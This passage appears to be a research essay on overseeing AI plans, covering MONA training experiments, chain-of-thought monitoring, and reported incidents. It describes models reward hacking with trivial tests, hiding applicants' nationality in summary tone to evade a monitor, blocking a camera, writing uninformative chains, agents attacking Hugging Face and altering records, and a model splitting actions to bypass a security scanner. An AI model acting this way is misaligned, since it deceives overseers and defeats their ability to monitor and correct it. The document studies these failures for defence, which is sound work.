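The check lets the system compare 100 times as many plans without raising the risk of deception, but a larger search would need a better check. Someone planning a week's work compares only a handful of plans, so even weak scruples and a quick look from a colleague are usually enough to prevent deception. A machine could consider the same kinds of plan, each with only human-like steps, but compare so many that it ends up with one people almost never choose.

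The check is much more useful if the system can't search for plans that pass it. If the operators see one final plan and the system can't submit another if they reject it, they can stop 99% of misleading plans no matter how many plans the system compared, as long as its search didn't favour plans that look good to them. The developers in Soares's story tried something similar by hiding rejections from the system, but the delays gave it enough information to work around the rejections.

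Under Christiano's plan, the overseer would stay slightly more capable than the model, so the check could improve along with the search. This works only if the overseer is honest, which again depends on the inductive argument behind iterated amplification.

Soares suggests two ways to solve the problem. Developers could build an AI for which deception never helps with any of its goals. It could then freely consider deceiving its operators and would always conclude that it shouldn't. In the laboratory example, this would mean changing the score so that a plan gains nothing when the operators check it less carefully. Alternatively, developers could make sure the AI never combines its techniques in a way that leads to deception. Soares thinks this would require a deep understanding of how the AI reasons, and probably many people to review each new combination that made it suddenly more successful.

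The danger he describes therefore arises only if several conditions hold besides having a capable system that takes human-like steps. Misleading people has to improve the system's score, and the search has to be wide enough to find a misleading plan without penalizing deception enough to reject it. The plan also has to pass whatever checks remain. Experiments are needed to find out how often training produces such a search.

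## Training by approval of each step

Besides checking a model's plans, developers can change what training rewards. Outcome supervision scores a model only on its results, so training reinforces whatever steps led to a good result, including steps that worked for reasons nobody foresaw. Process supervision instead rewards the model for how it reasons at each step.

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Ought, 2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for process supervision. One of their examples is a system that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. Developers could train it on the company's returns, so it learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate decisions that look good to a supervisor beforehand, and give the supervisor AI tools to examine each decision thoroughly.

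Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two reasons to train on a supervisor's judgement rather than results. Developers can use it for tasks such as long-range forecasting and theoretical research, which lack results to train on. It also gives a powerful system less reason to game a measure of success. For example, an adviser trained on investment returns gains by hiding a loss until the accounts close, while one trained on a supervisor's judgement gains only if the supervisor approves of the step that hides it.

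In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested process supervision on mathematics problems. A model that learned from people's judgements of each step picked out correct solutions more reliably than one that learned only from final answers. The experiment measured mathematical correctness, which doesn't depend on how a solution is used, so it didn't test whether sound steps can add up to something harmful.

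Rewarding each step doesn't prevent that if training also adds up the rewards, because a step then earns credit for what it makes possible later. David Lindner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Filan that people now often use "process supervision" to mean this kind of training. He and his colleagues had set out to study process supervision but gave their own method a new name.

### Steps that pay off only together

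*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes multi-step reward hacking, which step-by-step rewards can miss. In this kind of reward hacking, a high score depends on two or more steps together, none of which would be enough alone. The overseer may find each step acceptable even though the sequence defeats the purpose of the task. Spera's example had the same structure, since u and v unlocked the forbidden capability only as a pair, but in multi-step reward hacking, training teaches the model to find such combinations.

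Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action at step i with the highest expected value of

r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + … + γᵀ⁻ⁱ·r(T)

Here r(i) is the reward at step i, T is the last step, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", favours the action with the highest value of

r(i) + a(i)

where a(i) is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The optimisation is short-sighted because later rewards have dropped out. The model can still learn to carry out long plans, but the foresight has to come from the overseer.

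Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The model gets one score for the tests and another for the share of them its program passes. The scores in the table below are invented, but the weighting comes from one of the researchers' experiments, where the score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for passing them.

| Tests the model writes | Score for the tests | Share its program passes | Total that ordinary training rewards | What MONA rewards at the first step |
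|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1.0 | 60% | 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Easy | 0.8 | 100% | 0.08 + 1.00 = 1.08 | 0.08 |

Both methods use the same scores. Ordinary training favours the easy tests because they make the second step easier, while MONA favours the thorough ones because the overseer likes them slightly better.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in a simplified diagram of the training process, MONA gives a model no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. The model still has an incentive to influence the current reward and the overseer's approval, so it may try to make a bad step look good.

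### Tests that were too easy

The first experiment was a real version of this task. Gemini 1.5 Flash, by now an old Google model, wrote ten tests for each Python problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model graded whether the tests were correct, but the researchers didn't tell it to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. They wanted to imitate a developer who can only partly judge an AI's work and relies on the AI for the rest. They also told the model writing the tests and program that it was a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems for training to improve it.

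After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model was cheating. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, checking that the program left the already sorted list of numbers 1 to 5 unchanged. Its program returned whatever list it received. Every test was correct and the program passed them all, but the program couldn't sort anything.

The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA's models scored lower than ordinarily trained models on tests they wrote themselves, but higher on tests the researchers withheld. A developer who saw only the training scores would have chosen the worse model. Models tried cheating during training under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

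Filan asked Lindner why MONA's model didn't also write easy tests, since they were correct and would score just as high. Lindner thought the grader probably had a slight preference for thorough tests despite its instructions. The researchers hadn't tried a grader that scored only correctness, but Lindner expected the model would still have written reasonable tests, because that was its habit and nothing would push it to change. So MONA removes a reason to write easy tests, but it relies on the overseer or the model's existing habits to produce good ones.

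### Loan decisions and a hidden message

In the second experiment, the same model reviewed invented applications for $5,000 loans. It first summarised each application, and a monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. The model then read only its own summary and accepted or rejected the application.

The researchers built a bias into the correct answers. They marked applicants whose income exceeded their expenses as "accept" and the others as "reject", then reversed 30% of these labels at random. Finally, they made everyone with an "accept" label Welsh and everyone with a "reject" label English. Income and expenses therefore predicted 70% of the answers, and nationality predicted all of them.

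The model gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer. The best average it could get without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA's model got close to this. The ordinary model scored almost perfectly, although its summaries hardly ever triggered the monitor.

The ordinary model had learned to pass on nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary described her finances favourably and called teaching a stable profession. When the researchers changed only her nationality, the summary pointed out that she had very little money left over and recommended checking her employment history. A monitor looking for references to nationality had no reason to flag either summary. Changing applicants' nationalities made the ordinary model's score fall sharply but had no effect on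 MONA's.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded references to nationality. The model still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone instead. This suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide what it was doing. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before they trained it. The reward for correct decisions was enough to make it find another way to pass on the information.

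The researchers wanted MONA's lower score, because the ordinary model could do better only by using nationality. A bank that cared only about predicting repayment would consider the lower score a loss. MONA also doesn't stop the model from using nationality if a summary accidentally reveals it, since training still rewards correct decisions in the second step. Lindner guessed that stronger training might teach the model to detect such clues.

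### Blocking the camera

The third experiment used a simple computer game on a four-by-four grid. The model earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses a hundredth of a point for every move. It is supposed to push in only one box, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. But the model can block the camera with one box, push in the other, and then push in the first.

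Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, checked the outcome in the data that DeepMind released. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), he reports that after ordinary training, the model blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of games, and pushed in one box as intended in 7.7%. After training with MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

Farquhar and colleagues also used MONA to train a model that already cheated every time, and it learned the intended behaviour about as quickly as a new model did. This is good evidence that MONA works by changing what training rewards, not only by keeping the model from discovering the trick.

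The overseer in this experiment had an unusual advantage because the researchers calculated its approval from a strategy that already played the game as intended. When they added random errors to the approval, the model often failed unless training also counted rewards from several moves ahead. Counting rewards from further ahead helped the model finish the task, but counting them from too far ahead led it to block the camera again. When blocking the camera took more boxes, training could safely count rewards from further ahead. Developers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the shortest trick takes, so they would have to guess how far ahead is safe.

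### What happens without a reason to plan ahead

In the loan experiment, MONA removed the training pressure that selected the first step for its effect on the second, so nobody had to discover that a gloomy summary and a rejection could together carry out a forbidden policy. MONA doesn't verify that steps are safe in combination.

In Soares's laboratory, ordinary training would give credit to a dozen small requests early in the week if they helped a long request get through on Friday. MONA would give them credit only for their immediate reward and for looking useful to the overseer. An overseer who didn't know about the schedule would have no particular reason to approve of them, so training could stop favouring the plan without the overseer detecting or even imagining it.

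This is an advantage over inspecting every step, but it isn't a guarantee. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post about the paper also called *MONA*, acknowledge that the steps leading to a disastrous trick might each happen to be the one that looks best to people. They expect this to be much rarer than a trick that training selects for. That seems reasonable, although three small experiments can't show how rare it is.

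### Where approval comes from

The protection also depends on keeping actual results out of the overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by giving each summary to a copy of the model that wasn't being trained, letting the copy make the decision, and using the copy's score as the approval. The model again learned to hide a message in the tone of its summaries, because doing so swayed the copy and was rewarded with approval.

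They list several ways to decide on approval, which the table gives in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer decides | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Asks whether the step would help them finish the task themselves | The model can't learn plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Judges how useful the step looks, expecting the model to continue | The overseer may misjudge it |
| Asks a prediction market or a team of researchers | They may correctly predict a high score without mentioning that it comes from cheating |
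| Finishes the task in a simulation and uses the score | The model may nudge the overseer into completing the trick |
| Lets the model finish the task in a simulation | The model can learn any trick that works in the simulation |
| Waits for the real result | This is ordinary training |

An overseer could move down this list unintentionally. Suppose a loan manager notices that decisions turn out well after summaries with a certain tone, and starts approving of that tone without knowing why it helps. The manager is still judging one summary at a time, but past results now shape those judgements. To keep the protection, overseers would have to approve a step because they understand how it helps, not because similar steps have worked before.

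### Ngo's objection

In *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), Ngo questioned whether short-sighted training helps at all when the overseer looks ahead. Filan described one of Ngo's examples, in which an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines the finished book, expects it to sell well and approves the paragraph, without realising that the book will be propaganda for AI. By looking ahead, the overseer has rewarded the first step of a long plan to mislead people.

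Lindner agreed that a model which planned this way could get the highest possible score under MONA. He thought training was unlikely to produce such a model, because training improves a model gradually and the early steps of a trick usually look strange to people. An overseer who finds a step slightly odd will score it slightly lower than a normal one, which is enough to train the model away from it.

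Filan then worked out that approval would go wrong when overseers foresee the high score but not the cheating. If they don't foresee the score, they have no reason to approve the step that leads to it, and if they foresee both, they will disapprove. For example, an AI might propose setting up a company, and the overseer might correctly predict large profits without realising that they will come from something shady. Lindner thought such cases were less likely than the other two, but accepted that a prediction market could produce them and said there was no general solution yet.

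Ngo also argued that short-sighted training needn't produce a model that thinks only about the present, and that judging the future value of every step is harder than scoring results. A defender of short-sighted training accepted both points but thought mistakes in approval would do less damage. Suppose an AI that collects berries decides to take over the world to get more of them. An overseer who counts berries would reward this, but one who judges the AI's actions would see the attempt and disapprove. Judging actions works for an obvious takeover, but less well for one that begins with something as ordinary as setting up a company.

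A model may also have goals before this training starts, or develop them during it. Farquhar and colleagues warn that it could think about its own situation and take a step now that commits its future self to pursuing those goals. MONA wouldn't reward the step for its later effects, but it wouldn't necessarily discourage it either. If Soares's system already cared about getting its experiments done, it could plan the Friday schedule even though training had never rewarded such a plan. MONA therefore deals with the search for good results that the training process carries out, not with a search that the model carries out itself.

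### How much ability is lost

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a match that included move 37, which experts at first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty learning this move, since an overseer won't approve of a move without seeing its point. Filan, who follows computer Go, wasn't sure this was a good example, because commentators seemed to understand the move fairly quickly. He thought some openings programs have discovered would be harder to learn, because people see why they work only after following the game for about ten more moves.

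MONA can still produce a model that outperforms its overseer. Suppose the overseer is an expert who can estimate the total score they would get from any position, written V. MONA then chooses the action with the highest value of

r + V(next position)

The expert's own choice is one of the options, so the model's choice is at least as good by this measure. A standard theorem of reinforcement learning shows that a model that does this at every step will score at least as well overall as the expert. It may score much better, because recognising a good idea is often easier than having one. Lindner said he often sees student research proposals that he considers excellent but would never have thought of himself. He suggested that a model trained on such judgements could become a much better researcher than he is.

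How much ability the model loses also depends on how long each step is. Lindner advised choosing the longest step in which the model can't do catastrophic harm or set up something irreversible. For example, developers might let an agent work for an hour and then judge its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result. Longer steps give the model more freedom to find good methods, but MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding experiment, models sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs.

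A reader of the blog post suggested that overseers should prefer several steps that make sense to one leap they can't follow, even if the leap is correct. This would train the model to take steps that people can check, but the model would also lose some of its best ideas. Another reader worried that a model trained this way would learn to impress its judges without getting anything done. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, thought small mistakes would mostly waste time. If an overseer wrongly approves of opening a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table, they can approve of going back at the next step.

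The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the models of early 2025. They thought developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking in those models. They wanted the method ready for systems whose reward hacking nobody would notice.

### An overseer that has to learn

The overseer in the camera game knew the right way to play, but a real overseer often won't. Heath replaced that overseer with two simple programs that learned from examples of play. One estimated the chance that a move would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it would lead to cheating. The approval was the difference between the two estimates.

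His best model never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of games. A model that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that the training prevents it. He trained the model for only 1,536 moves, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of his results come from single runs. With more training, the model might learn to do the task as intended or to exploit its overseer's mistakes.

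## Readable reasoning in deployed models

Many leading AI models already write out their reasoning on hard problems before they answer or act. This chain of thought can run to thousands of words of planning, calculation and second thoughts. A person could have written most of these sentences, and people can usually follow them, so chains of thought are the closest thing in wide use to reasoning made of human-like steps. But the model writes the chain itself, whereas ordinary code would record the causal trace that Leahy wanted from cognitive emulation.

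A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that reads a model's chain of thought and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or review it more closely. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call such monitoring a unique opportunity for AI safety but warn that it may be fragile. They work at rival companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and at independent institutes.

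### Why a model might have to write things down

Monitoring works best if the model can't do the task without writing down its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues argue that long tasks require written reasoning because of the design of the Transformer, which nearly all leading models use. A Transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again.

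Suppose a model has 100 layers, each of which can do one step of a calculation. If the calculation has 1,000 steps and each depends on the one before, the model can do only 100 of them before it has to write down an intermediate result. It has to write at least nine of these results before it can give the answer.

This shows that the text must contain something the model uses, but people might not be able to understand it, because a model could in principle give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think this is unlikely by default, because models learn from so much human text that they tend to use words as people do.

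Ordinary training also puts little pressure on a model to make its chain of thought look innocent. Outcome supervision doesn't grade the chain, so a model that plans to cheat isn't penalized for writing down the plan. Models caught cheating have written things like "Let's hack" in their chains.

But the argument covers only some of the reasoning on hard tasks. A model could write down the harmless part and work out the rest internally. Some harmful acts also need little reasoning, such as deleting a customer's files with one command. A monitor can catch these only if the model habitually mentions what it is about to do, and that habit can change.

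### Testing whether the chain is the reasoning

Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain reports the reasoning that produced the answer. Researchers can't measure it directly because they can't yet read most of what happens inside a model, so they change something and check whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews several of these experiments. In one, researchers truncated or reworded the chains of Claude models, or inserted mistakes into them. If a model gives the same answer after researchers break the argument for it, the argument probably didn't produce the answer.

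Researchers can also add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the model's answer but the chain never mentions it, the chain has left out a cause. Another test is to ask whether one river is longer than another, then reverse the question. A model might answer yes both times and give plausible reasons for each answer. At least one of those chains would then justify an answer that the model reached in some other way.

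*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) concluded that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* reports a similar finding for three reasoning models of that period, although it tested only hints about the user's opinion, on multiple-choice questions. Korbak and colleagues also accept that chains of thought are incomplete, citing work from Anthropic by Chen and colleagues (2025) among other evidence.

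Most of these experiments use short questions that a model can often answer without a chain of thought. The argument from the Transformer's design doesn't apply to such questions, so unfaithful chains there don't refute it. But they do show that a chain can read well and still be incomplete.

Monitoring doesn't require perfect faithfulness. A chain could leave out most of a calculation and still reveal a plan to cheat, or describe nearly everything accurately but omit the one fact that mattered. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore separates legibility (whether a reader can follow the chain) from coverage (whether the chain contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The landlord's system, for example, would produce a legible chain with poor coverage if it explained in clear English why a tenant needs no reminder but left out the bank record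 that determined its answer.

### How chains could become less useful

Training that rewards only results doesn't reward clear writing. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models trained this way drifted from legible English. They worry that chains of thought will drift further as developers scale up this kind of training.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had trouble reading chains of thought when it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) marks several passages whose meaning the investigators weren't sure of. The agents had also developed their own jargon, such as calling themselves "poisoned" if they had seen an answer in a way they thought would disqualify them. A chain of thought made of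 English words can therefore still need a lot of interpretation. The jargon needn't be a private language, though, since colleagues' notes to each other can be just as hard for an outsider to follow.

Developers could reward clear and honest chains of thought, much as process supervision rewards good steps. But a model penalised for writing about cheating may stop writing about it and keep cheating. Even developers who never grade the chain may influence it indirectly. The same network writes the chain and the answer, so training it to give answers that look good may also teach it to write chains that look good. And if developers use a monitor to find and fix training tasks that allow cheating, many rounds of training may leave them with models whose cheating the monitor misses.

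Korbak and colleagues think it plausible that rewarding better reasoning could improve alignment enough to justify a small loss of monitorability, so they don't conclude that developers should always avoid training on chains of thought. But training that makes reasoning steps look more acceptable can also make them weaker evidence of what the model is doing, which makes it harder to rely on human-like steps.

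### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chains of thought were less likely to contain incriminating information, and Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests in detail. In one set, Astra did a task without being encouraged to hide anything, and a second model acting as monitor answered a question about what Astra had done. The question might be whether a planted hint had influenced Astra's answer, which method Astra had used on a mathematics problem, or whether it had cheated on a coding task.

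In simplified form, the monitor's score was the share of real cases it caught multiplied by the share of innocent cases it cleared. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

| What the monitor could read | Result for Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| The chain of thought only | Worse at most lengths, with a smaller gap for longer chains |
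| Actions and final answers only | Better |
| The chain, actions and answers together | Worse at most lengths |

Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains, which often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Some were empty or nearly empty. In one set of health questions, though, longer chains didn't help. The planted information shifted Astra's answers, but the chains gave reasons that seemed unrelated to it. In a coding test, Astra often described a way of cheating as a normal way to organise code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it bypassing a restriction. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof that Astra was deliberately hiding anything.

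The better result for actions is also only partly reassuring. Astra's answers acknowledged the planted information more often in some tests, but in another test Astra was easier to catch mainly because it was worse at concealing a leak, rather than less inclined to.

OpenAI also tested how well models could follow instructions about their own chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. When the chains were 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI asked who was known by a certain nickname and told the models not to think about the question. The older models discussed the instruction and then named a likely answer in their chains. Astra described a quiet room with sunlight on a desk, and then answered correctly.

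The sentences about that room were all human-like but unrelated to the answer. However, Astra didn't need its chain of thought, because recalling a name takes little reasoning. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could use unrelated text to hide reasoning that a task required, so the argument from the Transformer's design still seems to hold for tasks that are hard enough.

But fewer tasks are now hard enough to require a written chain of thought. When OpenAI prevented Astra from writing one, the model could still do far more than earlier models. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggested that the length of the tasks it could complete this way might have grown about tenfold. For example, if an earlier model needed a chain for any task that would take a person more than two minutes, a tenfold increase would let its successor complete tasks that would take a person 20 minutes without writing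 anything a monitor could read.

OpenAI stressed that its findings came largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. That caveat is fair for the findings on evasion, but the shorter and less informative chains also appeared when nobody had told Astra to hide anything. OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better overall than its predecessor. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, the company's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, although the counts exclude any misbehaviour the monitor missed.

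OpenAI doesn't know why Astra can control its chains of thought so well. The ability grew during reinforcement learning, even though the company is fairly confident it wasn't grading the chains in any significant way. The revisions OpenAI listed up to 29 September didn't change its findings on monitorability.

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can send information through the same layers several times before producing a token. With ten passes through its 100 layers, the model in the earlier example could do all 1,000 steps of its calculation without producing any text. OpenAI is quite confident that Astra's design didn't cause the increase in its control over its chains of thought. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune were mainly worried that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo,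 a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard.

A developer who wants to rely on chains of thought would therefore also have to show what a model can do without them. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) makes this a condition of any convincing safety argument based on chains. Harmless-looking chains are not enough if the model could cause a catastrophe without writing any.

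### Readable steps that were plainly bad

The attack on Hugging Face began in July 2026, when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill. The company meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to pass anyway. Most seem to have targeted Hugging Face's systems to find out how the test was scored.

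Many of the agents knew they shouldn't be doing this. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. Another called the activity malicious and refused to take part. A third decided not to restart or delete the company's servers because of the ethical risks, but kept using access it wasn't entitled to. METR found that such hesitation very rarely limited what the agents did. The investigators examined samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts for this question, so the finding is better evidence that agents reasoned this way than of how many did.

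The chains of thought were useful here. The agents were strongly inclined to alter the record of their actions, but didn't seem inclined to disguise their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought. If so, this supports the argument that they reveal more when nobody grades them.

A person could follow these steps, and people do sometimes break a rule after admitting to themselves that they are breaking it. The steps were therefore human-like, but they were unsafe. The premise that human-like steps are safe fails here, regardless of how the steps fit together. A monitor that read one such sentence and understood what the agent was about to do would have had enough reason to stop it.

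The UK AI Security Institute found something similar when it gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation. When the instructions didn't specify whether Astra could use the internet, it took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet use, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. In a selected group of runs where such behaviour was more likely, Astra always considered in its chain of thought what the task allowed, but often went ahead anyway. It also often suspected that the environment was simulated, so these figures may overstate how often it would behave this way in a real environment.

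### Acceptable actions in an unacceptable sequence

Some failures are much harder to find in a single step. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. After several incidents during limited internal use, OpenAI paused access to it.

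In one incident, OpenAI asked the model to find a faster way to train a small language model and to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. But the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results on the website GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions instead, and spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access. A reviewer could see the problem without studying the whole hour, because publishing the results contradicted OpenAI's instructions.

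In another incident, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and tried to recover them. A security scanner blocked the attempt. The model then got past the scanner with a series of actions, none of which alone contained what the scanner was designed to detect. OpenAI concluded that a sequence of steps can lead to an outcome nobody would approve even when each step looks acceptable on its own.

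The argument from human-like steps can't rule out this kind of failure, but in this example a single step was enough to reveal it. The model wrote, both in its chain and in comments to the user, that it was trying to get around the scanner. Someone who read that sentence could have objected without seeing the rest. Only a control that examined each action separately, without the reasoning behind it, would have found nothing wrong. Whether a single step reveals a failure therefore depends on whether the step includes its stated purpose. If Astra's shorter chains are typical of later models, monitors will see that purpose less often.

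People can spread a harmful purpose over several steps too. OpenAI tests its models on conversations modelled on high-risk situations. Typically, no single message in these conversations reveals the user's harmful intent, but the whole conversation can.

Developers could respond by making checks on single actions stricter, but this is impractical over a long session. Suppose a check wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. The probability of at least one false alarm in a session with 5,000 harmless actions would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. A stricter check would interrupt the work even more often and still might not show how the actions were connected.

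OpenAI instead added a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops and looks for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can review it and let the model continue if nothing is wrong. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained the new model to remember them better. Forgetting instructions is another way for a sequence of actions to go wrong, because an action can look reasonable to anyone who sees only the last few minutes even though the user ruled it out two days earlier.

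To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards in the several weeks before its report of 20 July. This is useful evidence that watching the sequence helps. But OpenAI ran the test itself and didn't publish the rates, and the model didn't always repeat its misbehaviour in the recreated situations.

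### What many agents did together

A monitor that reads one agent's whole session may still miss what a group is doing. METR believes the agents on Hugging Face reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some took the lead and assigned work to others, who passed parts of it on. Some took risks that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, in order to get results that would help the rest. Agents that were about to finish handed their notes to agents with more time left.

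Many of these are things a good colleague would do. METR had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They found that 25 agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, 21 mentioned helping others, and 97 were interested in information about the scoring. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

The incident is therefore evidence that combining agents can add ability, as Christiano hoped, though here the extra ability was unwelcome. Many of the agents understood the attack well enough to write that it was out of scope, so the incident isn't an example of Yudkowsky's bureaucracy, in which good workers serve a harmful plan that none of them understands. In the period METR studied, the agents never found the general way to fool the scoring that they were looking for, and METR couldn't tell how much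 of their coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

Finding this out required reading the agents' chains of reasoning together as well as individually. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even at a million tokens each, one person reading full time would have needed about 30 years to finish them. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading.

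Sol made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Copies of Sol also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if Sol had.
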